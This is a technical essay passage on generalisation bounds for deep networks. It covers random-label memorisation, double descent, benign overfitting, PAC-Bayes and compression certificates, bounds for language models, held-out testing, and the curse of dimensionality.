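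Guessing gets 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks trained on random labels learned nothing useful for classifying new images. They still memorised all or nearly all of the training labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels. Regularisers raised test accuracy on true labels, to 89.05% for the small Inception network and 77.84% for Inception v3, but most networks could still fit random labels with them on.

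Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, so that they lie in some order, and gives each input a neuron that switches on just before it. Each neuron is off at all earlier inputs, so it can correct the output at its own input without changing the outputs at those. About 103,000 weights are enough for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, while the small Inception network has 1.6 million.

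A capacity-based bound depends on the class of networks, the number of examples and at most the images. None of these changed when the experiment replaced the true labels with random ones, so the bound has the same value in both cases. It must be at least 0.90, the gap for the network trained on random labels, so it cannot show that the gap on true labels is only 0.14. Uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model can change when one training example is replaced, cannot show this either, because it also does not depend on how the labels relate to the images.

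The conclusion does not cover bounds that use the labels or the weights found by training, which can give different values in the two cases. The table also shows a difference in accuracy that capacity cannot explain. Two networks of similar size both fit the true labels of CIFAR-10 perfectly, yet one classifies 86% of new images correctly and the other 52%.

### Double descent

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels instead of jumping to the level of guessing. This conflicts with an older warning from a standard textbook, quoted in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025), that a model with zero training error will typically generalise poorly.

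In the textbook account, test error falls as a model grows, because the model can represent more, and then rises as it begins to fit noise. In many cases the error falls a second time once the model is large enough to fit the training data exactly, a pattern called double descent. Wilson traces the first reports to 1989 and reproduces the effect in a linear model, so it does not require a deep network.

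Linear regression shows how fitting noisy labels produces the peak. Suppose there are n training examples, p independent, normally distributed inputs of variance 1 with one weight each, and label noise of variance σ². Fitting the noise adds an average of σ²·p/(n − p − 1) to the population risk if p is below n − 1, and σ²·n/(p − n − 1) if p is above n + 1. For 100 examples, the added risk is about σ² with 50 weights, 10σ² with 90, 11σ² with 110 and 0.11σ² with 1,000. From 99 to 101 weights, the average added risk is infinite.

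When the number of weights p equals the number of examples n, exactly one setting of the weights fits the data, and those weights may have to be enormous to fit the noise. With more weights than examples, infinitely many settings fit, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the shortest weight vector among them. This is because each update adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Any other exact solution differs from the one gradient descent finds by a vector at right angles to all those inputs, so it is longer. As p grows, there are more ways to fit the noise with small weights.

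More weights do not help if the signal is spread evenly over all the inputs, because the minimum-norm solution then misses most of it. With 1,000 inputs and 100 examples, it misses about 90% of the signal.

### An example in which fitting noise does little harm

A small change to the linear model keeps the signal. One input s is +1 or −1, and the label is y = βs plus noise of variance σ². The model also has p extra inputs unrelated to the label, each with variance 1/p. These extra inputs form a vector z of length about 1, and when p is very large, the vectors of any two examples are almost at right angles. Suppose there are n = 1,000 examples and p = 1,000,000 extra inputs.

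The model's output is a·s + v·z. To fit example i exactly, v·zᵢ has to equal the remainder rᵢ = yᵢ − a·sᵢ. Because the zᵢ have length 1 and are almost perpendicular, the shortest v that does this is the sum of all the rᵢzᵢ, and its squared length is the sum of the rᵢ². The shortest solution overall therefore minimises

a² + (y₁ − a·s₁)² + … + (yₙ − a·sₙ)²

This is ordinary least squares with a slight penalty on a, and the answer is a = (s₁y₁ + … + sₙyₙ)/(n + 1). The large coefficient a is thus an average over all the examples, and its error adds only about σ²/n to the population risk. The rest of the noise goes into v. On a fresh input z is almost perpendicular to all the zᵢ, so v·z is small, with a variance of about nσ²/p. Altogether,

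population risk ≈ σ² × (1 + 1/n + n/p) = 1.002σ²

No model can have a test error below σ², so fitting every noisy label exactly adds almost nothing to the error, which is called benign overfitting. In general, it requires the inputs to have few high-variance directions compared with n, and far more than n low-variance ones. Bartlett and colleagues found the exact conditions, which Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) restate in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*.

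The harm is small only on average over fresh inputs, and the output can still be extremely sensitive to changes in particular directions. The vector v has a length of about 32σ, so a change of length 1 to the extra inputs in the direction of v shifts the output by about 32σ. A random change of the same length shifts it by about 0.03σ.

A uniform bound cannot explain the good average performance either. In overparameterised linear regression, the trained model has zero training error however noisy the labels are, so the gap between its test and training error is about the noise variance, σ². Negrea and colleagues proved that, for any class that contains the trained model with probability above two thirds, no uniform bound converges to 1.5σ² or less as the problem grows.

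### Trimming the class

After the random-label experiment, many researchers tried to rescue uniform convergence by considering fewer networks. Training never reaches most of the networks an architecture can represent, so they counted only those with small weights, or with weights close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter tested how such bounds change with the number of training images, n. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one image per update, until 99% of the training images were classified correctly by at least a fixed margin. The test error fell as n^−0.43, but the weights moved further from their starting values with more data, and the bounds grew as n^0.68. Doubling the data cut the test error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by about 60%. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

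They then constructed a problem in which even the most severe trimming fails. Each input combines a short signal, 2yu, with noise made up of D random numbers, each with variance 32/D. Here y is the input's label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. A linear classifier starts from zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example. Its weights on the signal become 2nu, and its weights on the noise become the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

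With n = 1,000 and D = 10 million, the outputs are easy to work out. Multiply each output by the right answer, so that a positive number means a correct prediction:

- On a fresh example the signal contributes 4, and the noise contributes a random amount of typical size 0.32. Errors are practically impossible.
- A training example contains a noise vector that is itself part of the weights, with a squared length of about 32. The total is 4 + 32 = 36.
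- If someone reverses the sign of that noise vector and leaves the signal alone, the total is 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier is wrong.

The classifier therefore gets every example wrong in a mirrored copy of its own training set. The noise is symmetric, so the mirrored set is just as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound can ignore a small fraction δ of all possible training sets. On each remaining set, it must cover the gap between error on that set and population error for every classifier that training can produce from any remaining set. For δ up to a quarter, some training set and its mirror image must both remain. The classifier trained on the first has a negligible population error of at most ε but an error of 100% on the second, so the uniform bound is at least 1 − ε. This holds even though the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent reaches,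 all of which generalise well.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons. The two classes were points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as they added training data, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them.

This does not contradict the theorem that uniform convergence holds exactly when capacity is finite. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, uniform convergence can be necessary for learning a class under every distribution and still fail to explain why one algorithm generalises on one distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter note that their negative result concerns two-sided bounds, which also forbid a training error far above the population error. A purely one-sided bound might escape it,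 though they knew of no technique that gives one. The result also does not rule out that uniform convergence succeeds when training includes an explicit penalty on the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture, but do not prove, that ordinary deep networks resemble their examples, with a simple overall decision boundary and many tiny irregularities around the training points.

### Bounding a simpler stand-in

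Negrea and colleagues replied that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They introduce a surrogate, a second model that behaves like the trained one but depends less closely on the training data, and split the gap into three parts:

gap of trained model = (difference in population risk) + (gap of surrogate) + (difference in empirical risk)

The trained model's generalisation gap is the sum of three parts: its population risk minus the surrogate's, the surrogate's own generalisation gap, and the surrogate's empirical risk minus the trained model's. Only the second part needs a uniform bound. In overparameterised linear regression, the surrogate is the minimum-norm exact fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. The surrogate's gap shrinks under the conditions for benign overfitting. Its error on the noisy training labels stays at about σ², the noise variance,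 which accounts for the part of the trained model's gap that does not shrink.

They did the same for a simplified version of the mirror-image problem. Inputs are strings of 2d bits, and the classifier is wrong only on strings outside the training set that are the exact opposite of a training string. The classifier fails on the mirrored training set, but the surrogate seldom does, because it replaces the first k bits of each training string with random bits, drawn afresh for each test point. For strings of 100 bits and a million examples, replacing 30 bits is enough for their theorem to limit the expected gap to about 1.3%.

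This answers the claim that uniform convergence has no role when models fit their data exactly. It is less useful for computing a numerical bound for a particular trained network. The linear surrogate requires noise-free labels, which nobody has in practice, and the bit-string classifier is defined in terms of the correct rule, which is not available for a task such as classifying photographs.

### A preference for simple functions

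Wilson objects more broadly that researchers were surprised only because they relied on the wrong part of the old theory. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity penalise a class of functions for everything it could represent. He recommends combining a very flexible class with a soft preference that ranks some functions above others without excluding any.

Wilson's main example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of x. It fits a straight line when the points lie on one, because higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. When the data are pure noise, it uses the high powers and fits every point. Wilson also repeats the experiment with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, a classical model that predicts from similarities between inputs. It too fits every altered CIFAR-10 label, and its accuracy on new images declines gradually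 as more labels are altered.

The theory he favours changes the counting argument for N models by giving a larger share of the allowance for failure to models ranked highly by a preference fixed beforehand, rather than dividing it equally. A highly ranked model therefore has a tighter bound, however many others the class contains. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to probability distributions over models. Such bounds can pass the random-label test, because a network that has memorised noise generally needs a longer description than one that has found a pattern. However, Nagarajan and Kolter showed that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in their constructions.

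Researchers also disagree about why networks tend to learn simple functions. Zhang and colleagues pointed to stochastic gradient descent, which favours short solutions in linear models. Wilson cites experiments in which gradient descent without random batches did nearly as well, and others in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low and got competitive results. He concludes that good solutions take up far more of the space of weights than bad ones. He considers it an open question why this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

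Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that "simplicity" explains much here. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a class of models to a small gap between training and test error. Newer accounts call an individual model simple because its weights are small or its description is short, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects those properties to success on new data. Evidence supports their doubt about small weights. When Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a linear method, the solution with the smallest norm had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images, the norm rose to 390 but the test error halved.

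The objection is weaker against the weighted bounds, which are theorems about individual models. But those theorems hold for any preference fixed before the data arrive, including a preference for complicated functions. They do not explain why training on photographs should produce a function that ranks highly under that preference, so they cannot guarantee a small gap before training starts. After training, anyone can compute the bound for the trained network and check whether it is below 100%.

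## Generalisation bounds with informative numbers

The bounds that failed the random-label experiment did not depend on the particular weights that training produced. The simplest way to use those weights is to count the bits needed to encode the trained network.

### Short descriptions

Suppose that, before seeing any training data, someone gives each possible model h a positive number P(h), and that these numbers add up to at most 1. Such a list of numbers is a prior. In the counting argument for N models, model h now gets the share δ·P(h) of the permitted failure probability δ instead of an equal share. For n training examples and losses in a range of width Δ, setting Hoeffding's limit e^(−2nε²/Δ²) equal to δ·P(h) and solving for ε gives

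gap of h ≤ Δ·√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every model at once, including the one that training produces.

If each model h has a binary code of L(h) bits, and no code is the beginning of another, then the values 2^−L(h) add up to at most 1 and can serve as the prior P(h). The term ln(1/P(h)) is then about 0.69 × L(h). Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, call this an instance of Occam's razor, because the bound is tighter for models that compress to short programs.

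A network trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 must fit into 1,436 bits, or about 180 bytes, for the bound to guarantee a generalisation gap of at most 10 percentage points with 99% confidence. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has 1.6 million weights. At 32 bits each, they take up 51 million bits, and the bound on the gap is about 1,900%.

The bound is tighter for models that make no training mistakes, as Zhao shows for finite classes. A model with a true error rate above ε classifies all n examples correctly with probability at most e^(−εn), so the square root disappears and the bound becomes (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n. For a 180-byte network with no training mistakes, this lowers the bound from 10% to 2%.

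Such a bound can also pass the random-label test. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information. A network that reproduces them all from the images must contain that information, so its code is on average at least that long. The square-root bound is then 107%, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network whose true gap is 90%. Zhou et al., in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, also found in experiments that networks tend to take more bits to describe the more they overfit.

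### Random weights

A weight is a continuous quantity, so under most natural priors any exact setting of the weights has probability zero, and ln(1/P(h)) is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by bounding the average loss of a whole cloud of networks. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Training produces a probability distribution Q over weights, and the network draws new weights from Q for each prediction. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the standard theorem:

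average gap under Q ≤ Δ·√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. If Q puts all its probability on a single model h, the divergence equals ln(1/P(h)), which gives the description-length bound again with a slightly larger confidence term.

Suppose P is a normal distribution around the starting weights, Q is a normal distribution around the trained weights, and both have standard deviation s in every direction. The divergence is then the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2s². If training moved the weights by a distance of 10 and the network still works with noise of s = 0.1 on every weight, the divergence is 5,000, and the bound on the gap is 22% for 50,000 examples. If the network tolerates s = 0.5, the divergence is 200 and the bound is 5%. A network that tolerates more noise needs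 less precise weights, so in effect it has a shorter description.

The prior must not depend on the training examples that enter the bound, but it can depend on other examples. Bazinet and colleagues trained a network on part of the data, centred the prior on the result, and computed the bound on the rest. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) instead takes its priors from differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example, and obtains informative bounds for standard deep networks on MNIST.

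### From digits to photographs

Dziugaite and Roy published the first informative bound for a deep network with far more weights than examples in 2017. They trained a distribution over the weights of a small network by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound directly, on a two-class version of the MNIST digits. Others turned to compression. Lotfi and colleagues trained networks inside a randomly chosen subspace with few dimensions, so that a short list of coordinates determined all the weights, and then rounded and compressed those coordinates. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, collect the results, some of them rounded:

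| Year | Data | What the bound covers | Test error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MNIST | network with random weights | 2.5% | 17% |
| 2019 | MNIST | compressed network | 1% | 46% |
| 2021 | MNIST | network with random weights | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 2022 | MNIST | compressed network | 1% | 11.6% |
| 2022 | CIFAR-10 | compressed network | not given | 58.2% |
| 2022 | CIFAR-100 | compressed network | not given | 94.6% |

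CIFAR-100 has 100 categories, so random guessing is wrong 99% of the time and an error bound of 94.6% is only just informative. The 2019 row comes from Zhou and colleagues, who also gave the first informative bounds for realistic networks on ImageNet. None of the bounds in the table covers the network an engineer would ordinarily train and use.

### A bound for language models, term by term

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and successive tokens in a text depend on one another. Whole documents are closer to i.i.d., but according to Finzi and colleagues, modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues nevertheless obtained the first informative bounds for language models by compressing the models more than a hundredfold. Finzi and colleagues say that such severe compression badly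 degrades the model.

In a second paper that year, Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead. For a fixed model, they compare the actual loss at each position in the training text with the average loss if the next token were redrawn given the same preceding text. The difference is zero on average whatever the preceding text, so over a long text the differences largely cancel, even though the tokens are not independent. Dividing the failure probability among all codes then extends the result to the trained model.

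Finzi and colleagues tightened this bound. Let C be the size of the model in bits times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens, and let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Up to a negligible confidence term,

gap ≤ C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

In their worked example, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so the loss from random guessing, ln V, is about 11. Each parameter takes 3 bits, and there are 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation according to scaling laws. C is then 3 × 0.69/20, or about 0.10, which they round up to 1/9.

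| Term | Where it comes from | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| C·ln V | length of the model's description | 1.22 |
| Σ·√C, with Σ about 0.1 | variation of the loss from token to token | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | smoothing, to keep the loss finite | 0.47 |
| quantisation gap | rounding the parameters to 3 bits | 0.10 |
| Total | | about 1.8 |

A nat is a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits. The training loss in the example is about 2 nats per token, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most 3.8. A loss of 2 is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 7 tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to guessing among about 45, compared with 50,000 for random guessing.

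Most of the improvement on the earlier bound is in the first term, which would be 11 × √(1/18), or 2.6 nats, in the square-root form. Finzi and colleagues replaced the square root of C with C itself and added a separate term for the variation of the loss, which is small in a good model. The bound improves in a similar way for classifiers that make no training mistakes.

The bound applies to an altered model, with parameters rounded to 3 bits and predictions mixed with random guessing. Without the guessing, the loss would have no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token almost no probability. The recommended share of guessing is C/(1 + C), or 10% in this example. About one in ten tokens generated by such a model would be chosen at random, so nobody would deploy it.

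The average is also unusual because it runs over new next tokens in contexts taken from the training text. A user's prompt is a new context, and the model creates more as it writes. Finzi and colleagues consider it intuitive that success in the training contexts should carry over to whole new sequences, but they do not prove it.

They computed the bound for the Pythia models, a family of open language models with up to 12 billion parameters, using 4 bits per parameter. They left out the largest model because it no longer worked after rounding. For the others, the variation and quantisation terms shrank as the models grew, but the two largest terms stayed the same because they depend only on the vocabulary, the bits per parameter and the ratio of parameters to tokens. Many open models train on more tokens than this ratio requires. At 200 tokens per parameter, the two largest terms would fall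 to about 0.12 and 0.15 nats if the model still worked at 3 bits per parameter.

Finzi and colleagues also measured description length without counting parameters. In this method, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training text one token at a time, encoding each token with the current model, and both sides then train on it. At the end, the receiver has the text and the trained model. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to send the text using the finished model, estimates the information in the model. This difference equals the area between the training loss curve and its final level. The estimate grows more slowly than the amount of data, so it predicts that the generalisation gap shrinks with scale. For the Pythia models, this method gives a worse bound than counting the bits in the parameters, but Finzi and colleagues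 expect it to give the better bound once models reach 20 to 30 billion parameters.

Counting works for these models because they have little storage relative to their data. With 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, a model has 0.15 bits of storage per token. A random token contains 15.6 bits, so the model could memorise at most about 1% of a random text. The small Inception network, also rounded to 3 bits per parameter, would have 96 bits of storage for each CIFAR-10 image, whose label contains only 3.3 bits.

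### A certificate that would also cover memorised labels

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) claim informative bounds for networks exactly as trained. In the revised version, they test 30 ImageNet networks with up to 645 million parameters. For a large vision transformer (a transformer applied to patches of an image) with a validation error of 20.3%, their upper bound on the error is 30.0%, with at least 95% confidence.

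Their method divides the possible images into 200 regions and counts the training images in each. The bound is the training error plus an amount calculated from these counts. This amount is the same for every network, and with their best choice of regions it is 26.5 percentage points. The transformer's training error is 3.5%, so its bound is 30.0%.

The random-label experiment contradicts this bound. Inception v3 learned 95.2% of randomly assigned ImageNet labels, so its training error was 4.8%. The images, and therefore the counts, are unchanged, so the bound on its error is 31.3%, but its true error is 99.9%. Than and Phan assume only i.i.d. data and a bounded loss, and images with random labels are still i.i.d. examples, so the theorem as stated cannot be correct. The mistake is probably in a step of the proof that holds the trained model fixed and treats the training examples in each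 region as fresh draws, although training used those examples to choose the model. The transformer's true error may well be below 30%, but the theorem does not establish this.

Other researchers also got much weaker bounds from the method. Bazinet and colleagues computed the bound for their own networks and got 87% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10, about the error rate of guessing. The MNIST network had a test error of 0.5%.

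### Certificates through a second model

Bazinet and colleagues bound an unmodified network by comparing it with a second model that is easier to certify. The network can be wrong only where the second model is wrong or where the two disagree, so

error of network ≤ error of second model + rate of disagreement

Measuring disagreement requires new images but no labels. For a residual network with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, the bound is 35.1% when a compression bound certifies the second model and 28.1% when a PAC-Bayes bound certifies it. The bound falls to 17.4% when the second model is an ordinary network trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest.

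The first two figures also depend heavily on testing on unseen data. Bazinet and colleagues first trained the second model on at least half of the available images, then used the rest to improve it and compute its bound. On CIFAR-10, the description of the improvement took only about 30 bytes in the compression experiment, and they note that the model improved only marginally, if at all. A network that hardly changes after its first stage of training is effectively fixed before the remaining images are used, so those images serve as a test set.

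Göring and colleagues obtain tighter bounds from the features in a network's last hidden layer. They classify each new image by the labels of the training images whose features are closest to its own. The bound adds up how often this nearest-neighbour rule is wrong, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often the network's answer changes when a fifth of the training data is left out. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, these rates are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Adding statistical margins brings the bound to 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%. They measure the first two rates on images held out of training and place their proof in the tradition of held-out testing.

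Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid held-out data and use the number of directions that the features of the training images occupy in each layer, ignoring directions with little variation. Their bound on the gap is of order

√( (1/n) × sum over layers of (width of layer + width of previous layer) × effective dimension )

where the effective dimension is that number of directions in the previous layer. With four layers of weights, every width equal to 512, an effective dimension of 5 and 50,000 examples, the expression is 0.64. The theorem also contains unspecified constants, so it does not give a percentage for any particular network. Its unconditional version uses the unknown data distribution as well as the sample. A second version needs only the training data, but it assumes that the sample reveals the relevant directions accurately enough, and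 Li and Xu describe checking this assumption as an open problem.

### The plain held-out test

Anyone who has labelled images that played no part in training can get a much tighter bound with less work. The network was fixed before these images came into use, so no description of it is necessary, and ln(1/P(h)) is zero. The formula at the start of the section reduces to

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

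where n is now the number of test images. For 50,000 images and 95% confidence, the added term is √(3.0/100,000), or 0.55 percentage points. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images. If they were fresh to the vision transformer of Than and Phan, its 20.3% error on them would give an upper bound of 20.9%. For the CIFAR-10 network of Göring and colleagues, the 10,000 standard test images give 4.3% + 1.2%, or 5.5%, compared with their 12.4%. They used the same images for their own bound, without the labels.

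The network's size, architecture and training method do not matter. Testing several networks and keeping the best adds little to the term, which rises from 0.55 to 1.0 percentage points for a thousand networks chosen before the test. However, if developers adjust their networks in response to the scores, the test images gradually become training data and this calculation no longer applies.

For average error on i.i.d. data, a certificate is therefore easy to obtain wherever labels are. Theory has to be useful in other ways, such as explaining why a network succeeds, which a test score cannot do. Göring and colleagues looked for a cause by adding a penalty that pushed the features of images from the same class apart. Training accuracy on a set of photographed house numbers stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards 10%, the level of guessing. Li and Xu report that the effective dimension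 often falls as networks become larger, which would help to explain why extra weights do so little harm.

A bound could also help decide whether an expensive training run is worthwhile, by predicting beforehand whether the network will generalise. Most of the bounds above cannot do this because they require the trained network. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for overparameterised models, no bound computed only from the training data and the learned model can be close to the true risk for every training method and every data distribution. Even if the bound may also depend on the training method, it cannot be tight for every distribution when the method does well on certain distributions, so a tight bound has to include assumptions about the data distribution.

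### New conditions and rare cases

Every bound in this section compares an average over a sample with an average over the distribution that produced the sample. If the data later come from a different distribution, the proofs do not apply. The error rate can still rise by at most the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of examples. This limit is useful when the mixture of cases changes slightly. But if a hospital replaces its scanner and every new image has a texture that no old image had, the largest difference is 1, and the limit allows any error rate.

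Göring and colleagues report certificates for ImageNet-V2, a second collection of photographs for the ImageNet categories, and say that their method extends to distribution shift. But they built the nearest-neighbour classifier from labelled images in the new collection and tested it on other images from the same collection. This gives an ordinary certificate for the new distribution, available only after the shift has happened and someone has labelled the new images. They warn that their guarantee does not cover robustness or the safety of deployment.

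A low overall error rate does not rule out a high error rate on rare inputs, even when the distribution stays the same. If a group makes up a fraction p of cases and the overall error rate is at most R, the error rate within the group can be as high as R/p. A certified error of 1% is therefore compatible with failure on every member of a group that makes up 1% of cases. A test set of 50,000 contains about five examples of a group that occurs once in 10,000 cases, too few to learn much about that group. A larger test set helps with groups that someone has defined and labelled, but showing by testing that a failure is extremely rare takes a great many examples.

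### Premise 2 before and after training

No theorem guarantees in advance that an image classifier with more weights than training examples will succeed on new data, so premise 2 still holds for these networks. All the informative bounds require the trained network, and the best of them also use data held out of training. Language models are a partial exception. The two largest terms in the bound of Finzi and colleagues are known before training starts, but the guarantee applies to an altered model and to contexts from its training data.

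Once a network has been trained, the missing theorem matters much less. A held-out test estimates its average error to within about half a percentage point, as long as the cases the network meets in use come from the same distribution as the test. But the test does not show how much data the next task will need. Premise 3 concerns whether that amount could grow exponentially with the number of input variables.

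## What the curse of dimensionality is

The mathematician Richard Bellman studied how to make a series of decisions that gives the best overall result. Comparing every possible series soon becomes impractical, since ten options at each of 20 stages give 10^20 series. Bellman (1954) wrote of the "price of excessive dimensionality". His method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last stage and stores the best choice for every possible state of the system in a table, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of stages. There can still be too many states, because if d variables describe the state and each can take ten values, the table has 10^d entries. *The Curse of Dimensionality* (Ellis, 2024) quotes the 1956 preface in which Bellman gave the problem that name.

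A grid with ten values per variable has ten points for one variable and ten billion for ten variables. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 variables, so its grid has 10^3072 points. If a network needed a training example near every grid point, nobody could collect enough data. Premise 3 of the argument from missing proofs is that no proven result rules out this requirement.

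### Four meanings of the phrase

The phrase now refers to four problems. In each, d is the number of input variables and ε is the acceptable error.

- Data: the number of examples that any method needs to get its error below ε, on the hardest function in some class, grows exponentially with d.
- Parameters: the number of adjustable constants that a model needs to come within ε of every function in the class grows exponentially with d.
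- Computation: the number of steps taken by the best possible algorithm grows exponentially with d. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Curse of dimension* gives numerical integration and global optimisation as examples and convex optimisation as an exception.
- Neighbourhoods: points scattered through a space of many dimensions are all far apart, at nearly equal distances, so a new input has no close neighbours among the training examples.

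A task can suffer from one of these but not another. Berner and colleagues give a lower bound on the error in approximating functions on the d-dimensional unit cube whose slope never exceeds 1. If the parameters depend continuously on the function, the largest error of a model with p parameters is at least of order p^(−1/d). For images of 28 × 28 pixels, an error of 0.1 would take about 10^784 parameters, ignoring constants. Very deep networks whose weights may jump when the function changes slightly can halve that exponent to 392. With certain special activation functions, a network of one fixed size can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy, because the digits of its weights can hold unlimited information. The number of parameters is then no longer a problem, but the digits must still be learned from training examples, so the need for data remains.

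A learning problem can require too much computation even when there is enough data. Suppose an unknown computer program of at most 1,000 bits produces the right answers. There are fewer than 2^1001 such programs. With 99% confidence, the counting bound for models without training mistakes limits the error of any of these programs that fits n examples to (1001·ln 2 + ln 100)/n. About 70,000 examples bring this below 1%, whether the inputs have ten variables or ten million. Finding the program by trying them all could take 10^301 attempts, and nobody knows a method that avoids such a search in every case.

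An error can also be easy to measure but hard to reduce. The population risk is an average over the whole input space, so it is an integral in d dimensions. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis* (Donoho, 2000) states that integrating on a grid to within an error of ε takes of order (1/ε)^d evaluations if all we know about the function is a limit on its slope. A held-out test uses random points instead of a grid. There is a small chance that the sample is misleading, but the margin of error does not depend on d.

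### Distances that become alike

Two random points in a unit square are 0.52 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so some pairs are much closer than others. In a unit cube with 3,072 dimensions, each coordinate adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance, which gives a total of about 512 and a distance of about 22.6. The random variations in the coordinates largely cancel, so the standard deviation is only 0.24. If a new point and 50,000 training points are all random, the nearest training point is about 21.7 from the new point and the farthest is about 23.6.

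A method that predicts from the closest training example would therefore copy an example barely closer than the rest. Widening the neighbourhood does not help much, because a neighbourhood that holds many of the points is no longer local. Ellis calculates how large a box must be to hold half of the points in a cube. The box must cover 79% of each edge in three dimensions and, by the same formula, 99.98% in 3,072 dimensions.

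Methods that do not rely on neighbours can work well in such a space. In linear regression with 3,072 independent, normally distributed inputs, about 34,000 examples are enough to reduce the risk added by noisy labels to a tenth of the noise variance. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to d. The cancelling of random variations can be useful, and Donoho counts it among the "blessings of dimensionality". It makes random vectors nearly perpendicular in the example of benign overfitting.

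The calculation of distances also assumes that the coordinates vary independently, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph do not. The nearest-neighbour rule of Göring and colleagues had an error of just 5.7% on CIFAR-10 when it compared images using a trained network's features.

### How fast any method can learn a smooth function

The best-known result about data concerns regression. Each label is f(x) plus random noise, x lies in the unit cube, and f has s derivatives of bounded size. Charles Stone found the minimax rate for this class in 1982, the fastest rate at which any method can reduce its error on the hardest function. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) restates it. With n examples, the expected squared error falls as

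n^(−2s/(2s + d))

For s = 1, a simple method reaches this rate. It divides the cube into cells of side h and predicts the average label in each cell. Within a cell, f varies by an amount of order h, which adds a term of order h² to the squared error. A cell contains about nh^d examples, so the noise in its average adds a term of about 1/(nh^d). Smaller cells reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is smallest when the two terms are about equal, at h = n^(−1/(2 + d)), which gives a squared error of order n^(−2/(2 + d)).

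To halve the squared error, one needs 2^((2s + d)/(2s)) times as much data:

| Input variables | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 times | 2.1 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 | 64 times | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 100 | 2 × 10^15 times | 64 times | 2.8 times |
| 3,072 | 10^463 times | 3 × 10^46 times | 84,000 times |

For s = 1 and 100 variables, the factor is 2^51. Smoothness helps a great deal, but only if the number of derivatives keeps pace with the number of variables. Donoho gives the bound for functions with limited slope and estimates that an accuracy of 0.1 takes trillions of examples. If the unknown constant in the bound is 1, just ten variables require about that many.

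The rate leaves out that constant, which can depend on d, so it describes how slowly the error falls but not how large it is at the start. If the inputs are spread evenly over the unit cube, a function whose slope never exceeds 1 has a variance of at most 1/π², about 0.1, in any number of dimensions. Always predicting the function's average therefore gives a mean squared error of at most about 0.1. The curse matters when a task needs more detail than the average provides.

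### Bumps that a sample cannot detect

Stone's rate is a limit for every possible method. The proof builds a family of functions that differ in more places than the examples can cover. It again divides the cube into h^(−d) cells of side h, and puts a small bump in each cell, pointing either up or down. A bump that narrow can have a height of order h^s without breaking the limit on the derivatives. Every pattern of up and down bumps gives an allowed function, so the family contains 2^(number of cells) functions.

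An example in one cell carries no information about the bump in any other cell. In a cell without examples, any method has to guess the direction of the bump, and half of its guesses will be wrong. Noise makes matters worse, because one example in a cell is not enough to tell a low bump from a hollow. With noise of variance 1, it takes about 1/h^(2s) examples. To get most cells right, a method therefore needs about

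n ≈ h^(−d) × h^(−2s) = h^(−(2s + d))

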